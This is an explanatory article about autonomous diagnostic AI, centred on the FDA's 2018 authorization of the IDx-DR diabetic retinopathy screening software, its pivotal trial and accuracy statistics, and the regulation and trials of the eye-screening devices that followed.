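# Diagnostic AI cleared to work without clinician review

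## What does it mean for a diagnostic AI to work without clinician review?

Autonomous diagnostic AI is software whose result is used in a patient's care without a clinician interpreting the image or checking the result. Most medical AI is assistive, meaning that it marks, measures or ranks findings for a clinician who makes the diagnosis. Autonomous software reached the market in 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if untreated. Autonomous software that examines chest X-rays, skin lesions and mammograms has since been certified in Europe.

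These products replace the clinician only in interpreting the image. A person still takes the picture, and a doctor still treats anyone who turns out to be ill.

### Assistive, augmentative, autonomous

A detailed set of definitions comes from medical billing. American doctors report their services for payment using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI services into three classes by the software's output. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel that runs the codes revised the scheme in May 2026, after applicants and reviewers asked for clearer boundaries between the classes. By then the panel had accepted 43 codes that carry one of the three labels.

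Under the AMA's definitions, assistive software supplies clinically relevant data but doesn't calculate a score, assign a category or draw a conclusion. A physician has to interpret the output and write the report. Augmentative software derives a new value, such as a risk score or an index, but doesn't reach an independent conclusion. The value must be more than a sum or average of the inputs. Autonomous software derives such values and also generates the interpretation, with no physician involved at the time.

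An earlier edition, the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), gave software that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram as an example of assistive AI. Its augmentative example was software that estimates, without an invasive procedure, how well blood flows past a narrowed coronary artery, and its autonomous example was retinal imaging. A physician had to interpret and report the two heart tests but did not have to do either for the retinal imaging.

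Radiology companies use similar categories with different names. Vara, a Berlin firm that makes breast-screening software, distinguishes between tools that mark a suspicious region, tools that also grade how suspicious it is, and autonomous tools that report a case in place of a radiologist. "Assistive AI" usually covers both marking and grading, since a clinician still makes the diagnosis. One product can also combine assistive and autonomous functions. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes an eye-screening device with a handheld camera. The device's developers call its image-quality checker assistive, although the diagnosis that follows is autonomous.

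The AMA splits the autonomous class into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or a course of action that a physician must accept or reject, so a system can be classed as autonomous even though it changes nothing until a doctor agrees. At Level II, the physician gets a reasonable chance, for example through an alert, to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician steps in. In the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*, Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that drafted the taxonomy, stressed that autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician".

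A family doctor who receives the message "refer to an eye specialist" decides what to do with the patient, but usually can't judge whether the software read the retina correctly. The doctor's freedom to ignore the result is therefore not a check on its accuracy. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, describe primary care providers who relay such results without any expertise in eye disease.

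Engineers and regulators distinguish a human in the loop, who must review each case before the result takes effect, from a human on the loop, who supervises the system as a whole and can intervene but does not review each case. At Level III, the AMA wants the physician on the loop, overseeing how the software performs, typically over many interventions, without approving each one. Vara also uses "human on the loop" to describe its breast software. The company monitors each screening site and returns the site to full reading by radiologists when warning signals go outside set limits.

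### Two ways of removing the reader

Eye screening gives a refer or do-not-refer result at the point of care. A medical assistant in a primary care office, who need not know anything about eyes, photographs both retinas of a patient with diabetes. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), the clinics' existing staff did this after four hours of training. The software first checks whether the pictures are sharp and cover the right area, and if they keep failing, it prompts the operator to use drops that widen the pupil. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, or AAO (2018), it then reports either that the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy and should see an eye care professional, or that the test is negative and the patient should come back in 12 months. Some patients get neither result because their images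 are too poor. Imageability, the share of patients for whom the system gets images good enough to return a result, was 96% in the trial.

The software replaces the person who used to read the patient's photograph. Under older telemedicine schemes, clinics sent photographs to a remote reading network and waited for a human grader. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes the 2018 software, since renamed, as working without a specialist or a reading network, with the result appearing during the visit and going straight into the health record. The primary care doctor passes the result on, and an ophthalmologist examines only the patients the software flagged. Hanhart and colleagues estimate that the others could make up 85 to 90% of everyone screened.

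In the other arrangement, autonomous reporting of normal scans, the software alone closes the cases it scores as clearly normal and a clinician reads the rest. Breast screening is one example. Vara, which makes an autonomous product for it, writes that screening programmes read each mammogram twice, although around 97% are normal. With Vara's product, a radiographer still takes the image, but radiologists no longer read the scans scored as clearly normal. They still read all the others, so the software alone never calls a woman back for more tests. When a hospital uses the same arrangement for chest X-rays, the doctor who ordered the image is also involved, and receives a report that no radiologist wrote.

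In both arrangements, a specialist sees only the cases the software marks as positive. A false positive leads to an unnecessary visit or reading. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that a needless referral will not raise the risk of needless treatment, because an eye care provider evaluates everyone the software refers. But when the software misses a case, the patient is sent home with an all-clear.

But the patients' alternatives are very different. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so for many of them the alternative to the software is no examination. In an organised breast-screening programme, two radiologists would otherwise have read the woman's mammogram. Software with an error rate that makes it clearly better than no examination may still be worse than two radiologists.

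### What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers evaluate these systems against a reference standard, an independent diagnosis that they treat as the truth. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The software typically computes a score, and its makers choose an operating point, the threshold at which the result switches from negative to positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so the software catches more disease but also raises more false alarms.

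Abràmoff and colleagues found that the first eye device had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 91%. If software with those rates tests 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, it flags 87 of the sick patients and misses 13. It clears 819 of the 900 healthy patients and refers the other 81 unnecessarily. Of the 168 referrals, 87 are correct, so the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) is about 52%. Of the 832 all-clears, 819 are correct, so the negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) is about 98%.

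Patients and their doctors know only the result, not the truth behind it, so the predictive values answer the question they actually have. Both values depend on how common the disease is. Here is the same software in three groups of 1,000 people:

| Patients with the disease | Found | Missed | Needless referrals | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 209 | 31 | 68 | 75% | 96% |
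| 100 | 87 | 13 | 81 | 52% | 98% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 88 | 16% | 99.7% |

When 20 people in 1,000 are ill, about five referrals in six are needless, and yet nothing about the software has changed.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is, so a trial's figure may not hold in ordinary screening. Abràmoff and colleagues' raw counts (173 of 198 diseased patients flagged, 65 of 621 others flagged wrongly) give a positive predictive value of about 73%. But about 24% of their patients had the disease, partly because the investigators deliberately recruited more people who had it. Abràmoff and colleagues put prevalence in ordinary screening at 10 to 15%, and Hanhart and colleagues give a range of 12 to 51% for positive predictive value in that setting. The top of that range fits the worked example. The bottom is harder to explain, because with 10% of patients diseased and a sensitivity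 of 87%, a positive predictive value of 12% would require a specificity of around 29%. Either the disease was much rarer in some of the screening clinics, or the software did far worse there than in the trial.

Negative predictive value has the opposite fault, because it can make a poor program look good. A program that cleared all 1,000 patients without analysing any images would score 90% in the worked example and 98% in the group with 20 sick people. So when a company sells software that closes normal scans, and 97% of scans in the population are normal, a high negative predictive value proves little by itself. A better measure is how many of the people with disease had their scans closed.

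### How regulators sort the devices

The FDA puts medical devices into Classes I, II and III by risk, and a maker can reach the market by three main routes. Most use 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety. If a device is of a new type with no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which the FDA grants when the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks and suitable controls exist. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency then creates a new category, and the device can serve as a predicate for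 later ones. Premarket approval, the most stringent route, applies to Class III devices, such as those that sustain life or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the maker must supply enough valid scientific evidence to show that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

AI makers rarely take that last route. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, of which 96.2% were 510(k) clearances, 2.5% De Novo grants and 1.3% premarket approvals. Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices.

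The FDA regulates retinal diagnostic software as a Class II device with special controls, which are requirements for a whole type of device. The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Title 21* require makers to measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, to provide a training program for taking good images, and to warn users that the device "provides a screening diagnosis only". None of the special controls requires a clinician to look at the image.

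A medical device needs CE marking, a certification that lets its maker sell it across the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sorts devices into four main classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest risk). The manufacturer determines the class by checking the device's intended purpose against 22 rules, as Norway's medical products agency (DMP) explains in *Classification of medical devices*. A device in Class IIa or above must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated for the task.

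Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in Class IIa, according to the text reproduced by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. The software moves up to Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that official guidance lists melanoma image analysis as an example of Class III. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the device rules, including clarifications to Rule 11 that should keep software with little effect on patients out of the higher classes.

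Rule 11 classifies software by how much harm a bad decision could do, regardless of whether a clinician checks the output. Many people assume that the higher the stakes, the more likely a human is to review each decision before it takes effect. One interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) ruled out proactive systems "without human oversight in areas of high risk". If that assumption is true of medicine, we would expect a clinician to review every patient's result when software screens for blinding eye disease, melanoma or breast cancer.

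## How did the first device win FDA authorization in 2018?

On April 11, 2018, the FDA authorized the first diagnostic AI that could be used without a clinician checking each result. The product was IDx-DR, eye-screening software from IDx, a company in Coralville, Iowa. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the software as LumineticsCore.

Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, founded IDx in 2010, according to the American Medical Association's *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*. The FDA's decision summary, republished by the medical-device consultancy Innolitics, dates the De Novo request to January 12, 2018. In February the agency gave the product "breakthrough" status, which earns a device a quicker review, and it granted the request 89 days after the January date. An Iowa diabetes clinic began using the software in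 June. The trial paper did not come out until August 28, the date of the University of Iowa's *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018), so patients were getting results from the software before outside researchers could read the full trial.

### From photograph to result

To take the test, a patient sits at a Topcon NW400, a tabletop retinal camera. A clinic staff member photographs each eye twice, once centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, which gives the sharpest vision. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four pictures to IDx's servers.

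An image-quality algorithm checks the photographs within seconds. Abràmoff and colleagues describe it as a set of independent detectors for focus, color balance, exposure and whether the photographs cover the right part of the retina. If the photographs fail, the operator learns whether the problem is framing or image quality and tries again. After three failures, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops, waits up to half an hour and gets three more attempts. In the trial, about 65% of patients needed only one round of photographs, and about 24% needed the drops.

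Images of good quality go to the diagnostic algorithm. IDx-DR first searches them for the signs that eye doctors look for: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels), hemorrhages, and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). Each kind of lesion has its own detector. Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from labeled examples, and the developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another machine-learning algorithm then combines their outputs into a single result for the patient. Many other image-recognition programs, by contrast, learn to go from a whole image to an answer in one step. IDx-DR's analysis takes about 20 seconds, according to the University of Iowa.

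Abràmoff and colleagues expected this design to reduce racial bias, because a retinal hemorrhage is a sign of the disease in patients of any race. They also argue that overlapping detectors make the software less sensitive to small disturbances in an image. They found no significant difference in accuracy by sex, race or ethnicity in their trial, but with 198 diseased patients, the trial could have detected only a fairly large one. Specificity was higher in patients over 65, probably because younger people often have a shiny membrane on the retina that the software can mistake for exudates.

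A positive result reads "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional", according to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). Patients get the same wording whether they have early damage or are close to losing their sight.

A positive result means more than mild diabetic retinopathy (mtmDR). A patient has mtmDR if either eye is at level 35 or above on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale or has macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* notes that the ETDRS scale describes level 35 as mild, while a later international scale calls it moderate.

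IDx-DR doesn't learn from the patients it tests. A contractor locked the whole system before the trial began, so IDx couldn't adjust it during the trial. In *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, an editorial that accompanied the trial, Keane and Topol (2018) call it a common misconception that such software goes on learning "on the job". The FDA's regulation for this type of device, in the eCFR, adds to the confusion by defining it as software with "an adaptive algorithm".

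### A trial in ordinary clinics

Between January and July 2017, investigators enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites across the United States. None had been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the investigators excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or lasting vision loss. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before their four hours of training.

After the software's test, a professional photographer took a second set of images with a different camera. These photographs were in stereo and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a cross-section of the retina that shows swelling directly. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded retinal images for major drug trials, graded each patient's photographs without knowing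 the software's result, and the majority decided. The investigators therefore scored the software partly on disease that its own photographs could not show.

The trial was enrolling too few patients with disease to measure sensitivity well. Midway through, as planned in the protocol, the investigators began recruiting people with a high HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the previous few months. In the analysis, 101 of the 319 patients recruited this way (32%) had mtmDR, compared with 97 of the other 500 (19%). This enrichment can distort the accuracy figures. People with badly controlled diabetes may have more advanced damage, which is easier to spot and would inflate the software's measured sensitivity. Abràmoff and colleagues corrected specificity for enrichment but write that they planned no such correction for sensitivity, because the purpose was to find more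 severe cases. The FDA's summary, however, describes both figures as corrected.

| Measure | Stated goal | Floor in the formal test | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Imageability was 96.1%, well above the 80% that IDx had set as its target for newly trained operators.

To succeed, IDx had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and it did so comfortably. The investigators hoped to find 85% and 82.5%, figures that Abràmoff and colleagues attribute to both expected enrollment and regulatory requirements. The paper calls these higher figures "superiority endpoints" and reports that the software exceeded them. Keane and Topol rightly object that the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from below 85% to above it. The trial gives good evidence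 that the software catches more than 80% of cases like these, but its true sensitivity could easily be 83%.

Missing data make the figure even less certain. Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 finished all the procedures. The reading center had no complete grading for 40 of them, and the software returned no diagnosis for another 33, which left 819. As a worst case, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software had been wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. Sensitivity dropped to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. They note that both results are still above the floors, but Keane and Topol complain that they don't mention that sensitivity no longer meets the 85% goal. The FDA's summary gives the same two percentages for a different calculation, based on 35 ungraded patients who were all assumed to have the disease.

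Neither version includes the 33 patients whose pictures the software rejected, of whom 10 had mtmDR. If the clinic refers all 33, as a careful clinic would, 183 of the 208 patients with mtmDR (88%) get a referral, but so do 23 more people without it. If the clinic sends them home, 173 of the 208 (83%) get a referral.

### The patients it missed

The software missed 25 of the 198 patients with mtmDR. It flagged every patient at level 43 or above, so at least 24 of the 25 were at level 35, the mildest level that counts as mtmDR. This is reassuring because those patients had the most time for a later test to catch the disease.

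It also flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow on the retina. But with so few patients, software that missed one such case in ten would still have had about an 18% chance of finding all 16. Keane and Topol conclude that the trial can't establish how well the device detects the most severe forms.

The software's ability to detect macular edema is harder to judge. OCT scans showed swelling at the center of the retina in 19 patients, and the software flagged 16 of them. The Wisconsin readers, using their own stereo photographs, saw edema in only 6 of the 19. The software's photographs were flat and showed less of the eye, so it may have flagged many of these patients because of other damage. A referral is useful whatever triggered it, but this result isn't evidence that the software can detect edema.

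An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset before the trial, where sensitivity fell to 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues offer three explanations for the drop. First, experts had created the laboratory reference from the same photographs that the software analyzed, so disease outside the frame didn't count as a miss. Second, skilled photographers took the trial's reference images, while the software analyzed pictures taken by beginners. Third, the trial enrolled patients as they came to the clinic, which left less room for selecting favorable cases.

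A later trial by the same company makes the first explanation convincing. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias* tested a newer version of the software with a handheld camera and scored it against two reference standards. Its sensitivity was 97.3% per eye when Wisconsin readers graded the same handheld pictures, but 79.6% when they graded wide stereo photographs and OCT scans. Against that tougher standard, the readers reached only 67.2% from the handheld pictures alone. The higher score measures agreement with experts about a picture, but patients want to know whether their eyes are diseased. A sensitivity above 95% for this kind of software is a reason to check the reference standard.

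### Why the FDA accepted the risk

The FDA saw the device's benefit as getting more people screened. Muoio's *AI diagnostic tool plows through FDA clearance, but some experts not convinced* quotes Malvina Eydelman, who directed the agency's division for ophthalmic devices, as saying that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias* cites insurance claims in which only 15.3% of people with diabetes got regular eye exams. Both numbers can be right, because someone who goes every third year isn't a regular attender but still counts in the year of the visit. By either measure, many people with diabetes go unexamined, which is the strongest part of the FDA's case.

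The agency weighed this against the risk of false negatives, which it considered the main danger. It judged that risk low because the software was accurate, retinopathy develops slowly, and patients would come back for another test.

Diabetic retinopathy does progress slowly on average. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias* puts an untreated patient's risk of moving from more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy (mtmDR) to the proliferative stage at about 18.5% within three years. The risk of at least moderate vision loss is about 11% in the first year and 35% within three. A patient whom the software wrongly clears faces risks like these, not the figure of under 1.8% that the paper gives for a negative result. Since nearly all the patients missed in 2017 were at the mildest level, their risks were probably below those averages. A year's delay would do most of them little harm, but some could lose their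 sight.

The FDA reasoned that repeat screenings would give the software more chances to find disease it had missed. The misses are probably not random, so a second screening probably helps less than it would if they were, when 13 patients in 100 would be missed once and fewer than 2 would be missed twice. In a separate study for the FDA, three operators using two cameras put 24 people through the full imaging procedure ten times each, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. Consistency is desirable in a test, but it also means that a patient whose only hemorrhage lies outside the photographs will probably get the same wrong answer next year, unless the disease has spread.

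Screening also works only if people attend. Denmark has had a national eye-screening program since 2013, and *Attendance in a national screening program for diabetic retinopathy* followed 205,970 of its patients. Only 53% kept to their schedules. Another 35.5% had at least one long delay, and 11.5% attended once and never returned, without explanation. Patients with a delay were about 2.3 times as likely to progress to severe or proliferative disease. The delays may not account for all of that difference, since people whose retinopathy was already worse were also more likely to be late.

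The FDA worried less about false positives. It argued that a needless referral only gets the patient the yearly eye exam that guidelines already recommend, though too many could lead to "alarm fatigue". A correct referral helps only if the patient goes to the specialist, and the 2017 trial did not track whether patients went.

Later studies measured whether patients went to follow-up appointments. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomized trial of IDx-DR in young people with diabetes, 16 of the 25 with a positive result (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. In the comparison group, which got an ordinary referral for an eye exam, 22% went. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) summarizes a trial in Rwanda that randomly assigned 275 patients in need of referral to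 get their results immediately from AI software or later from human graders. About 52% of the first group and 40% of the second went to their appointments. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* pooled several such studies and also found higher attendance after AI screening, which it attributes to the instant result.

The software seems to get more people to a specialist, but a large minority still never go. Even people with very serious disease often miss follow-up. *Impact of Prior Diabetic Retinal Screening on Hospitalization and Ophthalmic Follow-Up* (2026) found that, among Americans newly diagnosed with proliferative retinopathy, 62.5% of those with a history of screening had a follow-up exam within 90 days, compared with 26.8% of those without one. If 100 people with mtmDR take the software's test, it refers 87, and if 64% of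 those go, a specialist sees 56. About 50 of the 100 might have seen an eye doctor that year anyway. The 64% comes from only 25 young people, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a clinic could gain more by following up on referrals than by buying more accurate software.

Two parts of the FDA's argument are also in tension. The benefit comes from people who don't go for eye exams, but part of the agency's answer to false negatives is that all patients should still see their eye doctor as usual, so that "some percentage" of the missed cases will be found there. That safeguard largely helps a different group of people. A missed diagnosis usually leaves someone who would have had no exam no worse off, unless the all-clear discourages them from going later. Someone who would have had an exam but takes the software's test instead may lose a chance of diagnosis. Savoy (2020), in *IDx-DR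 for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review for family doctors, warns that other serious eye conditions may go unnoticed if patients or clinicians put off the full exam. The case for the device is strongest in clinics whose patients rarely see an eye doctor, but the FDA did not limit its use to those clinics.

The FDA also did not require evidence that the software saves anyone's sight. Keane and Topol recall earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, which the FDA approved in 1998. By 2008 it was used in 74% of screening mammograms for patients on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, but a large study later concluded that it did not improve diagnostic accuracy. Two years after the IDx-DR decision, Savoy wrote that it was still unknown whether better detection would lead to less vision loss. More recently, Nichol and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous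 AI Clinical Trials*, report that an expert panel wanted trials to consider cost, access and follow-up care alongside accuracy. The gap in evidence is narrower for retinopathy software than it was for mammography software, because doctors already know that early treatment of retinopathy works. But in 2018 nobody had shown that the people flagged by the software would get that treatment.

### The conditions on the device

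The FDA attached six special controls to this type of device and added them to the federal regulations in January 2022.

| Special control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Software documentation built on a hazard analysis, with minimum camera specifications and a cybersecurity process | Faults or attacks that produce a wrong report, and images too poor to analyze |
| Clinical testing under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals and a check on variation between operators and cameras | Error rates that a laboratory test would hide |
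| A training program for taking and processing images | Bad photographs |
| Testing of how well that training works | A program that looks adequate on paper but leaves operators unable to take good pictures |
| A protocol that defines which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness | An update that alters the error rates without a new FDA review |
| Labeling with instructions, trial results and warnings | Use on the wrong patients or for the wrong disease, and too much faith in a negative result |

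The controls require the maker to provide most of the evidence before selling the device. None of them requires the maker to keep measuring sensitivity once clinics are using it.

The label also restricts clinics to using IDx-DR with the Topcon NW400, because the trial's accuracy figures apply only to pictures from that camera. In the company's later results with a handheld camera, which photographs less of the retina at lower contrast, sensitivity per patient was lower, at 81.5%.

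The device is only for adults who have never been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. People with a diagnosis need continuing care, and a negative result from a yearly screening test could interrupt it. The trial had also excluded people with past laser treatment or eye injections, so nobody knew how well the software would work on their retinas. Keane and Topol doubt that clinics can enforce this limit, because British research has found that patients often don't know what eye treatment they have had.

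The label also warns that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, an optic nerve disease that is more common in people with diabetes, and that patients should see an eye care provider for that. A negative result therefore does not mean that a patient's eyes are healthy. In the trial, Wisconsin readers noticed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 patients. The software gave 6 of them a negative result, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of those 6 had glaucoma. The software also gave a negative result to 13 of 26 patients with signs that can point to macular degeneration. An ophthalmologist doing a full exam would have had a chance to notice the signs in all of these patients.

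Under another warning, patients who get no result even after the drops should see an eye care provider, because the failure can be a sign of a problem such as a cataract or advanced retinopathy. The label also gives the ordinary doctor the job of acting on the result, not looking at the photographs: "Physicians should review IDx-DR results and advise patients" about referrals.

### The founder's trial and the specialists' scores

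Abràmoff was the trial's principal investigator and also the founder and president of IDx, which paid for the trial. James Folk, a coauthor of the paper, sat on the company's board. A company that stands to gain from a result can influence it in many ways, most of which can't be detected from the published numbers.

The trial's design closed off several ways for IDx to influence the result. The contractor that locked the software also held the images and results in escrow, so IDx could not access them until the data were final. Another contractor, the Emmes Corporation, managed and audited the sites, and the Wisconsin center graded the patients. The statisticians followed a plan fixed in advance and ran no interim analyses. In a statement on the website of Digital Diagnostics, Abràmoff calls the trial an "exceptionally rigorous study" and stresses that it had independent review. The trial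 was not fully independent, since one of the paper's authors worked for Emmes. Still, it is hard to see how IDx could have changed the count of 173 in 198.

These safeguards don't cover the paper's description of the count. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system "robustly exceeded" its goals, which is a generous reading of a confidence interval that starts at 81.8%. Muoio reports that the critics had interests of their own. Keane consulted for DeepMind, which had just published a study of its own eye software, and Topol advised Verily, another health technology company. But anyone can check their statistical objections against the paper's figures.

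The comparison with doctors is a weaker part of the paper. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had a sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same ETDRS standard. By those figures the software, at 87%, is more sensitive than the specialists. But the studies dated from 1993 to 2004, and no ophthalmologist examined the 2017 trial's patients for comparison.

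Newer evidence supports this. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim, Regillo and colleagues, 2022) used data from a rival product's trial, in which ophthalmologists examined 999 eyes through widened pupils and the Wisconsin center graded photographs of the same eyes. The doctors' sensitivity for mtmDR was 27.7%. General ophthalmologists found 35 of 170 diseased eyes, and retina specialists found 22 of 37. Several authors worked for the rival's maker, which stood to benefit if the doctors did poorly, but the result is close to the lower of the old figures.

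The eye doctors' specificity was 99.6%, far above what either company's software achieves, which suggests that they called an eye diseased only when the damage was plain. A reading center that studies enlarged photographs will find small hemorrhages that a doctor at the slit lamp overlooks or regards as mild. Many of the eyes counted as missed were probably near level 35, as the software's own misses were. The comparison therefore doesn't show that eye doctors miss three-quarters of the disease that matters. It does support a narrower conclusion, that IDx-DR finds more early retinopathy than a typical eye exam does, while the exam raises fewer false alarms and can pick up other diseases.

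The low scores also matter for the FDA's assurance that an eye care professional will examine everyone the software flags. If the specialist's exam is less sensitive than the software, the specialist will tell some patients with a correct positive result that nothing is wrong. A specialist who knows that the software flagged the patient will presumably look harder, but Lim and colleagues did not test that.

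## How accurate are the later eye devices, in their makers' trials and outside them?

The FDA's 2018 decision on IDx-DR created a new device category, so makers of similar software could later apply for 510(k) clearance with IDx-DR as their predicate. Three companies have done so: Eyenuk with EyeArt (2020), AEYE Health with AEYE-DS (2022) and iHealthScreen with iPredict-DR (2026). In the companies' own trials, these products found between 86% and 94% of cases of more than mild diabetic retinopathy (mtmDR). Independent researchers who ran eye-screening software on images from ordinary screening services got figures from 51% to 99%, depending on the product.

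### What a follower has to prove

Eyenuk designed its EyeArt trial for a De Novo request because no predicate existed when the trial began. IDx-DR reached the market first, so Eyenuk filed a 510(k) instead. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics republished, the agency accepted EyeArt as equivalent to IDx-DR even though its algorithms differ, it gives a result for each eye rather than for the patient, and it has an extra output for vision-threatening retinopathy. AEYE-DS can work from one photograph per eye, while IDx-DR needs two.

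The special controls apply to the whole device type, so each new maker has to run its own clinical tests and check its own training program rather than simply rely on IDx-DR's trial. The regulation sets no minimum accuracy, so the FDA judges whether a product's figures are good enough.

Updates to a cleared product can need much less evidence. Innolitics records that Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx) got clearance for a revised IDx-DR in June 2021 by submitting software and usability tests but no new clinical data. For the next version, cleared by the FDA in June 2022, the company ran the new software on stored photographs from the 2017 trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that accuracy barely changed. The main revision was a new image-quality checker. It accepted slightly more patients' first photographs (64.9%, up from 62.7%) but left slightly more patients with no final result (41 of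 850, up from 31).

Using stored photographs to compare two versions of a device on the same patients is inexpensive, but it can't fully test a quality checker. The operators in 2017 retook photographs when the old checker rejected them, and nobody knows which photographs they would have retaken with the new checker.

The predicate for iPredict-DR was the 2021 version of IDx-DR. That version had no trial of its own, so the comparison goes back to the 819 patients whom Abràmoff and colleagues analyzed in 2017.

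### The makers' trials compared

The table below uses the FDA's summaries and two papers. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS, and *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports the trial of Digital Diagnostics' handheld version. The EyeArt figures are whole-trial totals from the FDA (2023), and the iPredict-DR figures are from the FDA (2026). The goals are minimums for sensitivity and specificity.

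| Device and year of clearance | Patients | Images per eye | Needed dilation | Goals | Sensitivity | Specificity | Imageability | Had mtmDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (2018) | 819 | 2 | 24% | 75% / 77.5% | 87% | 90% | 96% | 24% |
| EyeArt (2020) | 655 | 2 | 13% of eyes | None given | 94% | 86% | 97% | 15% of eyes |
| AEYE-DS, tabletop camera (2022) | 462 | 1 | 12% | 82% / 87% | 93% | 91% | 99% | 12% |
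| AEYE-DS, handheld, first study (2024) | 317 | 1 | 10% | 82% / 87% | 92% | 94% | 99% | About 12% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, second study (2024) | 362 | 1 | 10% | 82% / 87% | 93% | 89% | 99% | About 12% |
| iPredict-DR (2026) | 871 | 2 | No drops used | None given | 86% | 92% | 99% | 25% |
| Digital Diagnostics, handheld (no clearance found) | 567 | 1 | 16% of eyes | About 75% / 77.5% | 82% | 82% | 96% | 39% |

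The specificity for IDx-DR is the raw figure; correcting for enrichment raises it to 91%. The disease rates for the two handheld AEYE-DS studies are calculated from their accuracy and predictive values. The goals for Digital Diagnostics' handheld version are calculated from the paper's confidence limits and p-values, and they match the minimums in the 2017 trial.

EyeArt has the highest sensitivity in the table, but Eyenuk tested it against an easier reference standard. Wisconsin readers graded stereo photographs of each patient without OCT scans, which had revealed most of the macular edema in the IDx-DR trial. Swelling visible only on a scan would therefore usually not have counted as a miss for EyeArt. Eyenuk also scored the software by eye, while the other companies' headline figures are by patient.

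EyeArt is most useful for unselected primary care patients, but primary care clinics enrolled only 45 of the trial's 655 patients in the order they arrived. EyeArt found all 11 diseased eyes in that group, too few to prove much. The clinics enrolled another 335 patients during a period when they could favor those at higher risk, and sensitivity in that group was 93%. The rest came from eye clinics.

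EyeArt's second output flags vision-threatening disease, which could help a clinic decide whom to send first. IDx-DR's single "refer" message can't do this. In the trial, EyeArt flagged 38 of the 41 eyes with vision-threatening disease and 87 eyes without it, so only 30% of the flags were correct.

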